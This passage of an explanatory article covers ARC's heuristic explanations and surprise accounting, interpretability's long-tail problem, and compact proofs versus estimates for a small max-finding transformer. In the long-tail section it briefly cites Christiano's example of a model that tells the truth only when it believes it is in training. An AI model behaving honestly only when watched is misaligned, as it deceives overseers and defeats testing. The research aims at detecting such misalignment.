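# Heuristic Explanations and Surprise Accounting for Neural Networks

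## What a complete mechanism would be, and why it is hard to give

A heuristic explanation uses a neural network's internal structure to explain why the network behaves as it does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed the idea. To build one, researchers start by assuming that the network's parts bear no special relation to one another, add each relation they find, and calculate a best estimate of what the network does, which later findings may change. ARC also proposed surprise accounting, which scores these explanations in bits. Both proposals respond to a long-standing difficulty, which is that researchers can measure what a neural network does much more easily than they can work out why it does it.

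### Networks, averages and sampling

A neural network is a function built from simple arithmetic. It takes a list of numbers, which may encode an image or a sentence, and passes them through a series of layers. In a typical layer, the network multiplies the incoming numbers by coefficients called weights, which are the same for every input, then adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The resulting numbers, which vary with the input, are the layer's activations, and each unit that produces one is a neuron.

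A network with a single input x and two neurons is enough to show this. Give the neurons the weights +1 and −1, and let the output be the sum of their activations:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For the input −3 the activations are 0 and 3, and the output is 3. The network computes the absolute value of x.

Developers train a large network instead of setting its weights by hand. They choose a loss, a number that measures how bad the output is on a given input, and a training procedure adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss. For example, a network that predicts the next word of a text has a high loss when it gives a low probability to the word that actually came next. The average depends on the input distribution, which specifies how likely each input is. A network's expected output is its average output over that distribution, with each input counted in proportion to its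 probability. If x follows the standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), the expected output of the two-neuron network is √(2/π), or about 0.798. Many questions about a network's behavior are also questions about averages. Accuracy is the average of a quantity that equals 1 when the network is right and 0 when it is wrong, and the probability of a dangerous output is the average of a quantity that equals 1 when the output is dangerous and 0 when it is not.

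The usual way to estimate an expected output is random sampling: draw n inputs from the distribution, run the network on each, and average the results. Write μ for the true expected output and σ² for the variance of the output, which is its average squared distance from μ. The sampling estimate then misses μ by

(1/n) × [(f(x₁) − μ) + … + (f(xₙ) − μ)].

Squaring the bracket gives n terms of the form (f(xᵢ) − μ)², each of which averages σ², together with cross terms that multiply the deviation on one input by the deviation on another. The cross terms average zero, because the inputs are independent and each deviation averages zero. That leaves nσ² divided by n², so

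expected squared error = σ²/n.

For the two-neuron network, σ² is 1 − 2/π, or about 0.363. The typical error is about 0.06 with 100 samples and about 0.006 with 10,000, so each further decimal digit takes a hundred times as many runs. The formula does not include the size of the network, so the error shrinks at the same rate for a model with a trillion weights, though each run takes more compute.

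The weights of the two-neuron network show that it computes the absolute value, so a short integral gives its average output, √(2/π), exactly and without sampling. Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, observes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that nobody can do this for a modern language model. He can give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 randomly generated math problems and find that it solves most of them, but he cannot predict the success rate by analyzing how the model works.

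### Circuits and complete mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to close this gap. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the goal reverse engineering, which means breaking down part of a network into a computational graph that a human can understand. Chris Olah, who led much of the early work on image networks, explains features and circuits in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. A feature is a describable property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear, and in the simplest case one neuron detects it. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, many neurons respond to curves, and in one small circuit an early curve detector influences a later one through a 5×5 grid of weights.

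The two main kinds of component in a large language model are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which contain the neurons and process the information at each position. Researchers commonly find circuits in these models by activation patching. They run the model on one prompt, replace a single component's activation with its value on a different prompt, and measure how much the answer changes. Components with a large effect go into the circuit. The researchers then test faithfulness by holding everything outside the circuit at its average activation and measuring how much of the original performance remains.

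A circuit that passes this test can still fall well short of a complete mechanism. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) illustrates this with the curve detectors. The early detector's response and the grid of weights between the two detectors are not enough to guarantee how the late detector will respond, because another neuron, an "anti-early curve detector", might cancel the signal. A complete mechanism would have to describe what each contributing part computes and how the results combine into the output. It would have to hold across the whole input distribution, including inputs unlike those used to find the circuit. It would also have to rule out interference from the rest of the network, which is the hardest requirement because it concerns everything the researcher has not described.

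In December 2025, researchers disagreed publicly about whether the field should aim for anything so demanding. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had once hoped to reverse-engineer models fully, but he had given up that hope by the time Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025. In December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had turned to narrower problems with measurable benefits. The team wrote that near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach. Among the obstacles it listed were superposition and self-repair. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons, so a single feature is spread over many neurons and a single neuron takes part in many features. In self-repair, later components make up for one that a researcher has disabled, so the experiment understates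 what that component normally does. The team also reported that dictionary learning, a family of methods for splitting activations into cleaner features, leaves a sizable approximation error that shows no sign of going away.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the larger goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao concedes that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, and that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. Gao is optimistic because of progress on those weaker tests. In 2022 researchers published a circuit for the simple behavior of identifying a sentence's indirect object. It included more than two dozen attention heads and left the MLPs unexplained. Gao's group now explains behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half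 a dozen attention channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the two results are not fully comparable, because the group trained new networks designed to be easier to interpret instead of analyzing an existing one.

### The long tail

A reader who replied to Gao objected to the goal of full human understanding because "reality is very detailed, AIs inherit a lot of that detail", and no person can hold all of it. On this view, it does not help much to ask only that a person be able to answer any particular question given enough time, because being certain of even one answer requires an argument that no hidden structure anywhere in the network overturns it.

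The long-tail problem is that much of a network's behavior may come from very many small, rarely used mechanisms that no short account covers. The term covers two things that can occur separately. A network may have a large number of small parts that each contribute a little (a tail of mechanisms). It may also behave quite differently from usual on rare cases (a tail of inputs).

The best-documented example of a long tail of mechanisms is in arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Using activation patching, they found a circuit that accounted for 96% of performance on average over the four basic operations, as measured by the score the model assigns to the correct answer. In Meta's Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer, were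 enough to produce correct answers, or about 3,200 neurons per operation. Almost half of the neurons important for one operation were not important for any of the other three.

One of these neurons is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or falls within some interval. Each raises the score of the correct answer slightly, and the model adds up these increases rather than working column by column as children learn to do. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", where a heuristic is a rule of thumb stored in a neuron (unrelated to ARC's heuristic explanations). When they disabled all the neurons of one heuristic type, accuracy on the prompts it applied to fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%. They attribute much of the remaining accuracy to the other heuristics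 that apply to the same prompt.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to a pattern that a person can recognize. But the model's errors are harder to explain than its successes. Wrong answers had more associated heuristic neurons than right ones, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis that the model fails on sums to which too few heuristics apply. The total push toward the correct number was slightly weaker on the sums that the model got wrong. Even for one operation on numbers below a thousand, then, predicting which sums will fail requires knowing the exact sizes of a great many small contributions, and a list of the types of heuristic is not enough.

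Later work suggests that the mechanism has a fairly consistent core as well as a long tail. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama-3 models on the same calculations written as symbols, word problems and Python code. The most important neurons overlapped across the formats, and the overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Neurons added beyond these were increasingly specific to one format. Part of this decline in overlap may be noise, since 100 prompts per operation and format rank weak neurons less reliably than strong ones, but it is what one would expect of a compact shared mechanism alongside many small special-purpose ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the phrase "motley mix of mechanisms" for the many circuits of varying quality that operate side by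 side in language models generally.

A tail of inputs can exist in a network with hardly any mechanisms at all. Add a third neuron to the two-neuron network, one that subtracts 5 from x before it applies ReLU, and give it an output weight of −10:

g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 10 × ReLU(x − 5)

The new network still computes the absolute value for every x up to 5, but at x = 6 it returns −4. Under the standard Gaussian distribution, x exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws, so 10,000 random samples have a 99.7% chance of missing the change, and the expected output moves by less than a millionth. Sampling has the same problem with any rare failure. If a failure has probability p, the variance of a single sample is close to p, so the typical error of an estimate from n samples is about √(p/n), which is larger than p until n passes 1/p. But anyone who reads the three weights and the constant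 can immediately see the exception above x = 5.

The tail of mechanisms makes it harder to work from the weights, because each added mechanism is one more to analyze. It does not make sampling harder, since the error σ²/n does not depend on whether an answer comes from one mechanism or from 3,200. In a large trained network the two tails may well coincide, with a rare input triggering one small mechanism among thousands. Christiano gives the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. It would perform very well on the training distribution, and its developers would not see the failure however many samples they drew from that distribution. He writes that developers who do not know why a network works have no idea which changes in its inputs might make it stop working.

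### Origins of the approach

ARC has approached the problem through estimates that remain open to revision. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, a 2022 paper by Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu about how mathematicians make good guesses without proofs, laid the groundwork. In a 2024 post, ARC proposed heuristic explanations as an alternative to formal proofs about neural networks, and surprise accounting as a way to measure their quality. During 2025 its researchers turned increasingly to the more practical test of whether an estimate deduced from the weights can be as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. In January 2026 ARC called this its growing focus and said the goal was generally easier than fully understanding a network, though still challenging. Christiano returned as executive director later that year and said he would spend the next six months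 mainly on finding mechanistic explanations of network behavior and using them to detect and correct misalignment.

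## Heuristic explanations and the presumption of independence

Nobody has proved that one tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, but mathematicians expect it because they know of nothing in the definition of π that favors one digit over another. ARC uses this example to illustrate the default assumption behind a heuristic explanation, which is that there is no structure until someone points some out. The estimate of 1/10 is defeasible, meaning that new facts can overturn it. For example, it would have to fall if someone discovered a rule that made zeros rarer beyond some point. A proof that the share is 1/10 would exclude any such rule.

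Proofs of this kind are so hard to find because proving a lack of structure means ruling out patterns that nobody has thought of. ARC considers this a key obstacle to proving things about large neural networks. A heuristic estimate, by contrast, may need only a few lines. For example, SHA-256 is a hash function, a circuit that scrambles its input into 256 output bits. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether any 256-bit input makes all the output bits zero. They treat the output bits as independent fair coin flips, which gives each input a chance of 2⁻²⁵⁶. There are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

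Christiano, Neyman and Xu contrast inductive reasoning, such as statistical inference, with the deductive reasoning of proofs and of the heuristic arguments they have in mind. Someone could count the zeros in the first million digits of π, find about 100,000, and conclude by induction that the overall share is 1/10 without any idea why. If someone computes 1,000 randomly chosen terms of a sum of 2²⁵⁶ terms and finds that each equals 7, a statistician infers that the other terms are probably similar and estimates the total at about 7 × 2²⁵⁶. A deductive estimate that started from zero for every term rises by only 7,000, because the calculation has determined only those 1,000 terms.

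Sampling gives a far better answer here. The three authors grant that it can be more convincing than a heuristic estimate, since it carries no risk of having overlooked a key consideration. They object that sampling works equally well on a circuit deliberately scrambled to hide its workings, so it cannot reveal why the circuit behaves as it does. They admit that they cannot formally define the distinction between sampling and heuristic estimation. Excluding randomized methods is not enough, because a deterministic program can evaluate the circuit at points that merely look random and reveal just as little about its structure.

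### The presumption of independence

The default assumption in these estimates is the presumption of independence. Given estimates for the probabilities of two events, A and B, and no knowledge of how they are related, it means estimating the probability of both as P(A) × P(B), and revising the estimate if a relation turns up. For two quantities X and Y, it means estimating the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. The idea is older than ARC. The mathematician Terence Tao described it in a 2012 blog post as the "basic heuristic", and Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), lists earlier arguments of the same kind, including one that Erdős and Ulam gave in 1971 for Fermat's last theorem.

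The standard illustration is twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, but calculating the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is extremely difficult. Presuming that the two events are independent gives a probability of about 1/ln²N, and hence about N/ln²N pairs up to N. That count grows without limit, so presuming independence again gives probability 1 to the twin prime conjecture, which holds that there are infinitely many pairs. Mathematicians have since found relations between the two events. The most important is that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

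The same steps applied to x and x + 1 also give N/ln²N pairs and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. This is wrong, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities measure only the uncertainty due to chance, such as whether a stretch of numbers happens to hold one pair or three, and leave out the possibility that someone will notice a relation that changes the whole calculation. An estimate of 100% can therefore be completely wrong, and it is impossible to tell from the estimate alone.

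Fermat's last theorem gives examples of both mild and drastic revisions to a heuristic estimate. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n > 2. In the mild case, n = 4, presuming that being a sum of two fourth powers is independent of being a fourth power gives a 2.8% chance of a solution. Checking one small case lowers this to 2.3%, and allowing for multiples of a solution also being solutions lowers it to 1.4%. Correcting for how fourth powers are spread out and for their remainders on division by 5 raises it to 2.2%. None of these adjustments changes the conclusion that a solution is unlikely.

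For n = 3, the same method predicts a solution with probability 1, and about three solutions among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which should happen by chance about 5% of the time. The real reason there are none is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Careful analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a related equation, a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, has no solutions, whereas the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many, thinly scattered. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988 by finding a solution.

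It is hard to say how often such reasoning succeeds. Christiano and colleagues took a random sample from Wikipedia's list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a heuristic argument they considered convincing for more than 75% of the list. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because, without a formal definition of a valid argument, they could not guard against their own bias or tell how often equally convincing arguments support false conclusions.

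Interpretability researchers rely on the same default when they accept the curve-detector circuit. ARC notes that they consider it reasonable to assume there is no "anti-early curve detector" if nobody has pointed one out. In effect, they presume that the other neurons' contributions to the late detector are independent of the early detector's activation. A strong early response then raises the best guess for the late response by the amount the weights imply. If someone finds a cancelling neuron, the guess should fall by the size of its contribution.

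An informal account of a circuit does not include a rule for making that revision. Two researchers can disagree about whether the circuit still explains curve detection given the newly found neuron, and have no calculation to settle it. An algorithm would take a formal heuristic explanation as input and return a number. The explanation would be uncertain and open to revision, like those in interpretability, but a machine could process it like a formal proof, whether or not a person could follow it.

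### The estimator G and its arguments

Christiano and colleagues model the algorithm on a proof verifier, a program that takes a mathematical statement and a purported proof and checks whether the proof is valid. Their heuristic estimator G takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns an estimate of Y that reflects those arguments, written G(Y | Π) in ARC's later papers. The estimator doesn't find the arguments itself, just as a verifier doesn't find the proof. Unlike a verifier, which establishes nothing until it receives a valid proof, G always returns an estimate, even when Π is empty. G takes a set of arguments rather than one because any of them may need correcting in light of another.

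For Boolean circuits, which compute with ones and zeros, a crude version of G takes a few lines of code. It sets each input to 1 with probability 1/2 and passes the probabilities through the gates, treating the inputs to every gate as independent. One three-input circuit in the 2022 paper outputs 1 when two AND gates differ. Each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8, so the estimate is (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%. The true figure is 25%, because the AND gates share an input and usually agree. In this setting, an argument specifies which correlations the algorithm should track instead of assuming independence.

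Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, illustrate the behavior they want from G with a sum of digits. Let Y be the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so

G(Y | ∅) = 20 × 4.5 = 90.

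Write π₁₀₁ for a proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5. (The papers label arguments with the letter π, which here has nothing to do with the number.) The proof consists of checking that 10.049875² < 101 < 10.049876². With this argument G should replace one 4.5 by 5 and leave the other nineteen digits alone:

G(Y | π₁₀₁) = 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5.

The sixth digit of √102 is 4, so once G is given that proof too, the estimate returns to 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90. After all twenty proofs it equals the true sum, 78. The sum of twenty random digits has a standard deviation of about 13, so the gap of 12 does not mean that the opening estimate overlooked anything. An argument can also change the estimate without determining a digit. If a rougher calculation showed only that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049879, the sixth digit would have to be 5, 6, 7 or 8, which average 6.5, and the opening estimate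 would rise from 90 to 92.

Adding up digits takes no special theory, but it is hard to find a single estimator G that behaves this sensibly on every expression and every set of arguments. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues proposed six properties that such an estimator should have.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Constants | G(c \| Π) = c for any fixed number c |
| Linearity | G(aX + bY \| Π) = a·G(X \| Π) + b·G(Y \| Π) |
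| Respect for proofs | A proof that X ≥ 0 can serve as an argument that keeps G(X \| Π) at or above 0, whatever else Π contains |
| Irrelevant arguments | Adding an argument that has no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X unchanged (stated informally) |
| Repetition and order | Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing |
| Presumption of independence | G(XY \| Π) = G(X \| Π) × G(Y \| Π) when no argument in Π relates X to Y (stated informally) |

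Plausible rules can easily break these requirements. Suppose G always returned the midpoint between the lowest and highest values proved possible. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so they add up to 1. The midpoint rule gives 1/2 for each, a total of 2, which violates linearity. The presumption of independence gives 1/4 for each.

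In 2022 the three authors knew of no estimator with all six properties. The best candidate they examined was cumulant propagation, which passes averages and correlations through a circuit step by step and sets any correlation it does not track to zero. By their account it has every property except respect for proofs. They give an example with three quantities X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance is 0.9 between X and Y and 0.9 between Y and Z, and nobody has computed the covariance between X and Z. With that last value set to zero, the estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is

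1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2.

A square cannot have a negative average, so the estimate of −1.2 must be wrong. Returning 0 whenever someone supplies a proof that the quantity is a square would break linearity, because the estimates of the separate terms would still add up to −1.2. In this case, a better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. This value assumes the least beyond the known facts, in the sense that it leaves the most randomness. For correlations among larger groups of quantities, Christiano and colleagues knew of no repair that avoids an exponential increase in computation.

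The 2022 paper shows that one estimator lacks one of the six properties and that a simple fix breaks another, but it doesn't prove that the six are incompatible. In 2024, ARC still considered linearity and respect for proofs sound requirements, but acknowledged that they aren't enough to determine G, since some estimators satisfy both and still give unreasonable answers.

### Errors that nobody can predict

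The 2024 paper proposes a further requirement, that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The idea comes from probability theory. If a forecaster expects tomorrow's evidence to raise her estimate, she should raise it today. Her present estimate should therefore equal the average of the estimates she might hold tomorrow, a rule that probability theory calls the law of iterated expectations. Christiano and colleagues carry it over to G as a property called iterated estimation:

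G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′) whenever Π′ is part of Π.

The outer G has only the arguments in the smaller set Π′ and has to estimate what the inner G, which has all of Π, will return. In the square-root example, when G has the proof for √101 but not yet the one for √102, its estimate is 90.5. If the next digit is d, the new estimate will be 5 + d + 18 × 4.5 = 86 + d. The default average for d is 4.5, so the best estimate of the new estimate is also 90.5. The actual digit, 4, lowered the estimate to 90, but nothing known beforehand favored a fall over a rise.

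Some poor estimators satisfy iterated estimation. Suppose G used the proof about √101 when asked for that digit but ignored it when asked for the sum, and went on returning 90. The estimate of the sum would never change, so predicting it would be trivial and the equation would hold. But the errors would follow a pattern, because the sum would tend to exceed 90 whenever the digit was high. Christiano and colleagues exclude such cases with a stronger property called error orthogonality. It requires that, by G's own estimate, the product of the error in Y and G's estimate of any other quantity X average zero, provided that G bases every estimate involved on arguments it already had when it estimated Y. If the average were not zero, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y.

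Both properties are hard to use because they concern G's estimates of its own output. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule that returns the present estimate whenever G has to estimate its future one, without improving any of G's other estimates. Even the simplest equation that follows from either property contains G's code inside the expression to be estimated, so it is little help to a researcher still looking for G.

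Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the outer G with an ordinary average over many similar problems. An estimator is called accurate with respect to a predictor X if, over some distribution of problems, error × X averages to zero. For example, suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard Gaussian variables. The estimate 3c₂ has the right average, and its error, 2c₁, is uncorrelated with the estimate. But the error does correlate with c₁ (2c₁ × c₁ averages to 2), so the estimator is not accurate with respect to c₁. Adding 2c₁ to the estimate would make it exact.

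This version avoids the self-reference but has other problems. One test was to estimate the average product of many correlated Gaussian quantities. Finding an accurate estimator that is a linear combination of a few simple predictors is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems for which researchers don't expect a fast algorithm. The other test was to estimate the permanent of a matrix, which is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. A regression on three simple estimates is accurate, but it sometimes returns a negative number for a matrix whose entries are all positive. A more natural way of combining the same estimates avoids this but is not accurate. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the approach was unlikely to succeed, and they left open how to state the requirement properly.

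### Choosing arguments selectively

Even if G met every requirement so far, its estimates would depend on which arguments it was given, so someone could skew an estimate using only true statements. In the example of the twenty square roots, nine of the sixth digits are 5 or more, and these add up to 60. Given proofs for only those nine, G returns 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. The other eleven add up to 18, and given proofs for only those, G returns 18 + 9 × 4.5 = 58.5. The true sum is 78. A proof verifier does not have this weakness, because a valid proof establishes its conclusion regardless of who supplied it or what they left out.

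The distortion grows with the number of terms. The sum of a million terms, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, is typically within a thousand or so of zero, but someone who reveals only the positive terms can push the estimate to about 500,000. Llama3-8B's arithmetic is similar in form, with thousands of neurons each adding a little to the score of an answer. Selective evidence can therefore do the most harm to explanations of networks with a long tail of small mechanisms.

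Christiano and colleagues looked for safeguards in 2022 and found that the obvious ones fail. One is a debate in which one side looks for arguments that raise the estimate and the other for arguments that lower it. This fails for an infinite sum with shrinking weights in which each term is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so that the average is zero. Each argument for a high total reveals a 2, while each argument for a low total reveals only a −1. If the sides take turns, the estimate rises without limit, although the true sum is finite. Proven bounds don't solve the problem either. Their paper constructs a quantity that certainly lies between −1 and 1, but for which a series of well-chosen arguments can move the estimate back and forth between the two ends forever.

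Christiano and colleagues reply that G's output is still a reasonable belief when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments. To handle untrusted arguments, someone would have to reason about how they were chosen, for instance by taking into account that a motivated advocate found nothing stronger. G cannot do this because it receives only the arguments, without information about their source. Christiano and colleagues also think that the failure to converge occurs only for "poorly behaved" quantities like the infinite sums above, though they have no definition that separates these from the rest. They say that if subtler cherry-picking affected quantities in general, it would call into question the entire project of formalizing heuristic arguments.

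This reply works best where many people have already looked for counterarguments. The 2022 paper's standard for such cases is an argument that keeps G's estimate close to a given value whatever other arguments are added, including misleading ones. The corrected estimate for twin primes is a good candidate, because any large revision to it would be a major event in number theory. A newly trained neural network has not had this kind of scrutiny. ARC hopes to make conclusions about networks robust by searching thoroughly enough for structure, and it later proposed surprise accounting partly as a way to tell when there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Robustness then depends on the search rather than on G, which offers little protection if the person in charge of the search wants a particular answer.

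An incomplete explanation can give a wrong estimate, as with the three-neuron network g, which departs from the absolute value only above x = 5. If an explanation covers only the first two neurons and treats the third as contributing nothing, the estimated probability of a negative output is zero. In fact, the output is negative whenever x exceeds 50/9, which happens about once in 70 million draws from the standard Gaussian. G would return zero whether a researcher overlooked the third neuron or deliberately left it out, because the arguments supplied would be the same.

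## Proof compared with estimate: a transformer that finds the maximum

A proof about the three-neuron network g would have to account for the third neuron. Proving that the output is never negative would require showing that this neuron cannot pull it below zero, but it does when x is above 50/9. ARC nevertheless considers proofs unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks, and it illustrates why with an experiment it funded on a network that finds the largest of four numbers.

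### The network and its proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. It has one attention head and no MLP. It scores each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting weights, and on average the copies were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Four numbers was the longest input for which the researchers could check every case.

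From the last position, the head divides its attention among the four numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much as a number one smaller. It then raises each number's score in proportion to its share of the attention. On the input 50, 20, 13, 12, practically all the attention goes to 50. On 50, 49, 49, 12, about 63% goes to 50 and 37% to the two 49s combined, so the margin between the scores of 50 and 49 is narrower. The order of the numbers and a direct path that carries the last number around the head also have small effects.

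Gross and colleagues turned this account into 102 proof strategies. Each starts with a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any such network. The rest is a record of running that calculation on one network's weights, which gives a lower bound on that network's accuracy. The record is much longer than the argument, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

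| Proof strategy | Operations (rounded) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force: run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic: check every combination of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic: check only pairs of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same, without multiplying out the matrices behind them | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

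The brute-force proof uses no understanding of the network. The cubic proof relies on a property of transformers with one attention head and no MLP. Take the input 10, 50, 30, 20. If the network answers 50 on every sequence that ends in 20, has 50 as its maximum, and contains at most one other distinct value, either 10 or 30, then it must also answer 50 on this input. The proof therefore only has to check combinations of a maximum, a last number and one other number, and there are at most 64³ of these. For each combination, it assumes the least favorable order of the numbers. The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force. It certifies about 16 million inputs and leaves about 790,000 undecided, although the network gets only about 13,000 wrong.

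### Why shorter proofs give looser bounds

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a pessimistic version of the faithfulness test for circuits, in which everything unexplained takes the value that most worsens the network's performance instead of its average value. A proof with a shorter calculation checks fewer cases individually, so it applies this worst-case assumption to more of the network.

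The sub-cubic proofs lose accuracy because they cannot go through every combination of three numbers. Instead, they split a sum into parts and find the worst value of each part separately. Suppose two parts of a network add −10 and +10 to the correct answer's score when some number y is high, and nothing when y is low. Their total effect is always zero. Minimizing them separately gives −10 for the first, which assumes y is high, and 0 for the second, which assumes y is low. The sum is −10, which no input produces. Gross and colleagues reduce the problem by moving the average effect of y from one part into the other before minimizing. Without this step, the 70.2% bound falls to 34.9%.

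Errors also grow when matrices are multiplied. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and a single pattern, that larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times as strong as the next. A short proof keeps only the strongest pattern in each matrix and bounds the remainder. In slides by the same team, Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), multiplying out the remainder exactly gives a largest difference within a row of about 1.8. Multiplying out only part of the product takes less computation and gives 5.7. Treating the matrices one at a time gives 97, an error term so large that the guarantee is worthless. These shortcuts overestimate because they use the sizes of the entries and ignore their signs. For example, 1 × 3 + (−1) × 3 is 0, but a bound that uses only sizes has to allow for 6, and the excess multiplies with each further matrix.

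Better understanding tightens the bounds. Among proofs of the same length that used only the strongest attention pattern, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks in which that pattern was more dominant, though in the clearest case the pattern's dominance accounted for only about 41% of the variation.

The gap between the worst-case and typical total error grows with the number of parts. If n parts each contribute an unexplained error of size ε, the errors can add up to nε. If their signs are independent, the total is typically about √n × ε. For 3,200 neurons, the number that handles one arithmetic operation in Llama3-8B, the worst case is 3,200ε and the typical total is about 57ε. A long tail of small mechanisms is therefore a particular problem for a proof that cannot show how the errors cancel.

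### An estimate for the same task

Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) replaced these worst-case assumptions with the presumption of independence. His network differs from the one in the proofs, although ARC published his draft alongside them as an explanation of the same model. Wu's network takes ten distinct numbers as input, so a brute-force proof would have to cover about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ inputs. He also measured soft accuracy, the average probability that the network gives to the correct answer.

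His calculation takes each possible maximum in turn, say 50, and works through the network in four steps:

1. For each possible last number, it finds how the attention score of the 50 is distributed, and how the score of a randomly chosen other number is distributed. This step is exact except for rounding.
2. It converts the scores into shares of attention, treating the scores of the other numbers as independent draws from the same distribution.
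3. It estimates the score of each possible answer as a sum of four contributions, and treats these as independent too. It also treats the attention a number receives as independent of the number itself, although larger numbers receive more.
4. It converts the scores into the probability of the answer 50, and takes the average.

Wu stores each distribution as ten values, the averages of its lowest tenth, its next tenth and so on. To combine two distributions, the program calculates a result for each of the 100 pairs of values, sorts the results and groups them into ten again. With n possible numbers, k inputs and b values per distribution, the amount of computation grows as n³ + n² log k × b² log b. It grows only logarithmically with the length of the input, whereas the number of cases in a brute-force proof grows exponentially. The estimate took about three seconds on Wu's computer.

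For the fully trained network, Wu's estimate was 0.99992, against a true soft accuracy of 0.99990. The cubic proof, which covers an easier version of the task, gives a bound more than four percentage points below the true accuracy on that version. Wu's estimate is less accurate about failures, since it puts the shortfall from perfect accuracy at 0.00008 when it is 0.00010, a fifth too low. Wu then added random noise to every weight to produce 100 damaged networks. On these the estimate was about 2.5 percentage points too high on average, whereas a valid lower bound can never be too high. Storing more values per distribution lowered the estimate on all five networks he tried, so part of the excess may come from rounding.

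Sampling is enough to find the accuracy of Gross and colleagues' network, since 10,000 random inputs would typically give it to within 0.0003. The estimate is interesting because it comes from the weights, and because Wu did not use the estimate's accuracy to decide how to refine it. He had not yet scored it by surprise accounting, and strongly suspected that it would need too many bits.

### Later compact proofs

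The first network had no MLP, and most of a language model's neurons are in its MLPs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons that adds two numbers, a and b, and gives the remainder on division by 59. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles on a circle, but had checked the MLP only by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron contributes one rectangle to an approximation of the area under a curve. With k standing for the angle per unit, the area is

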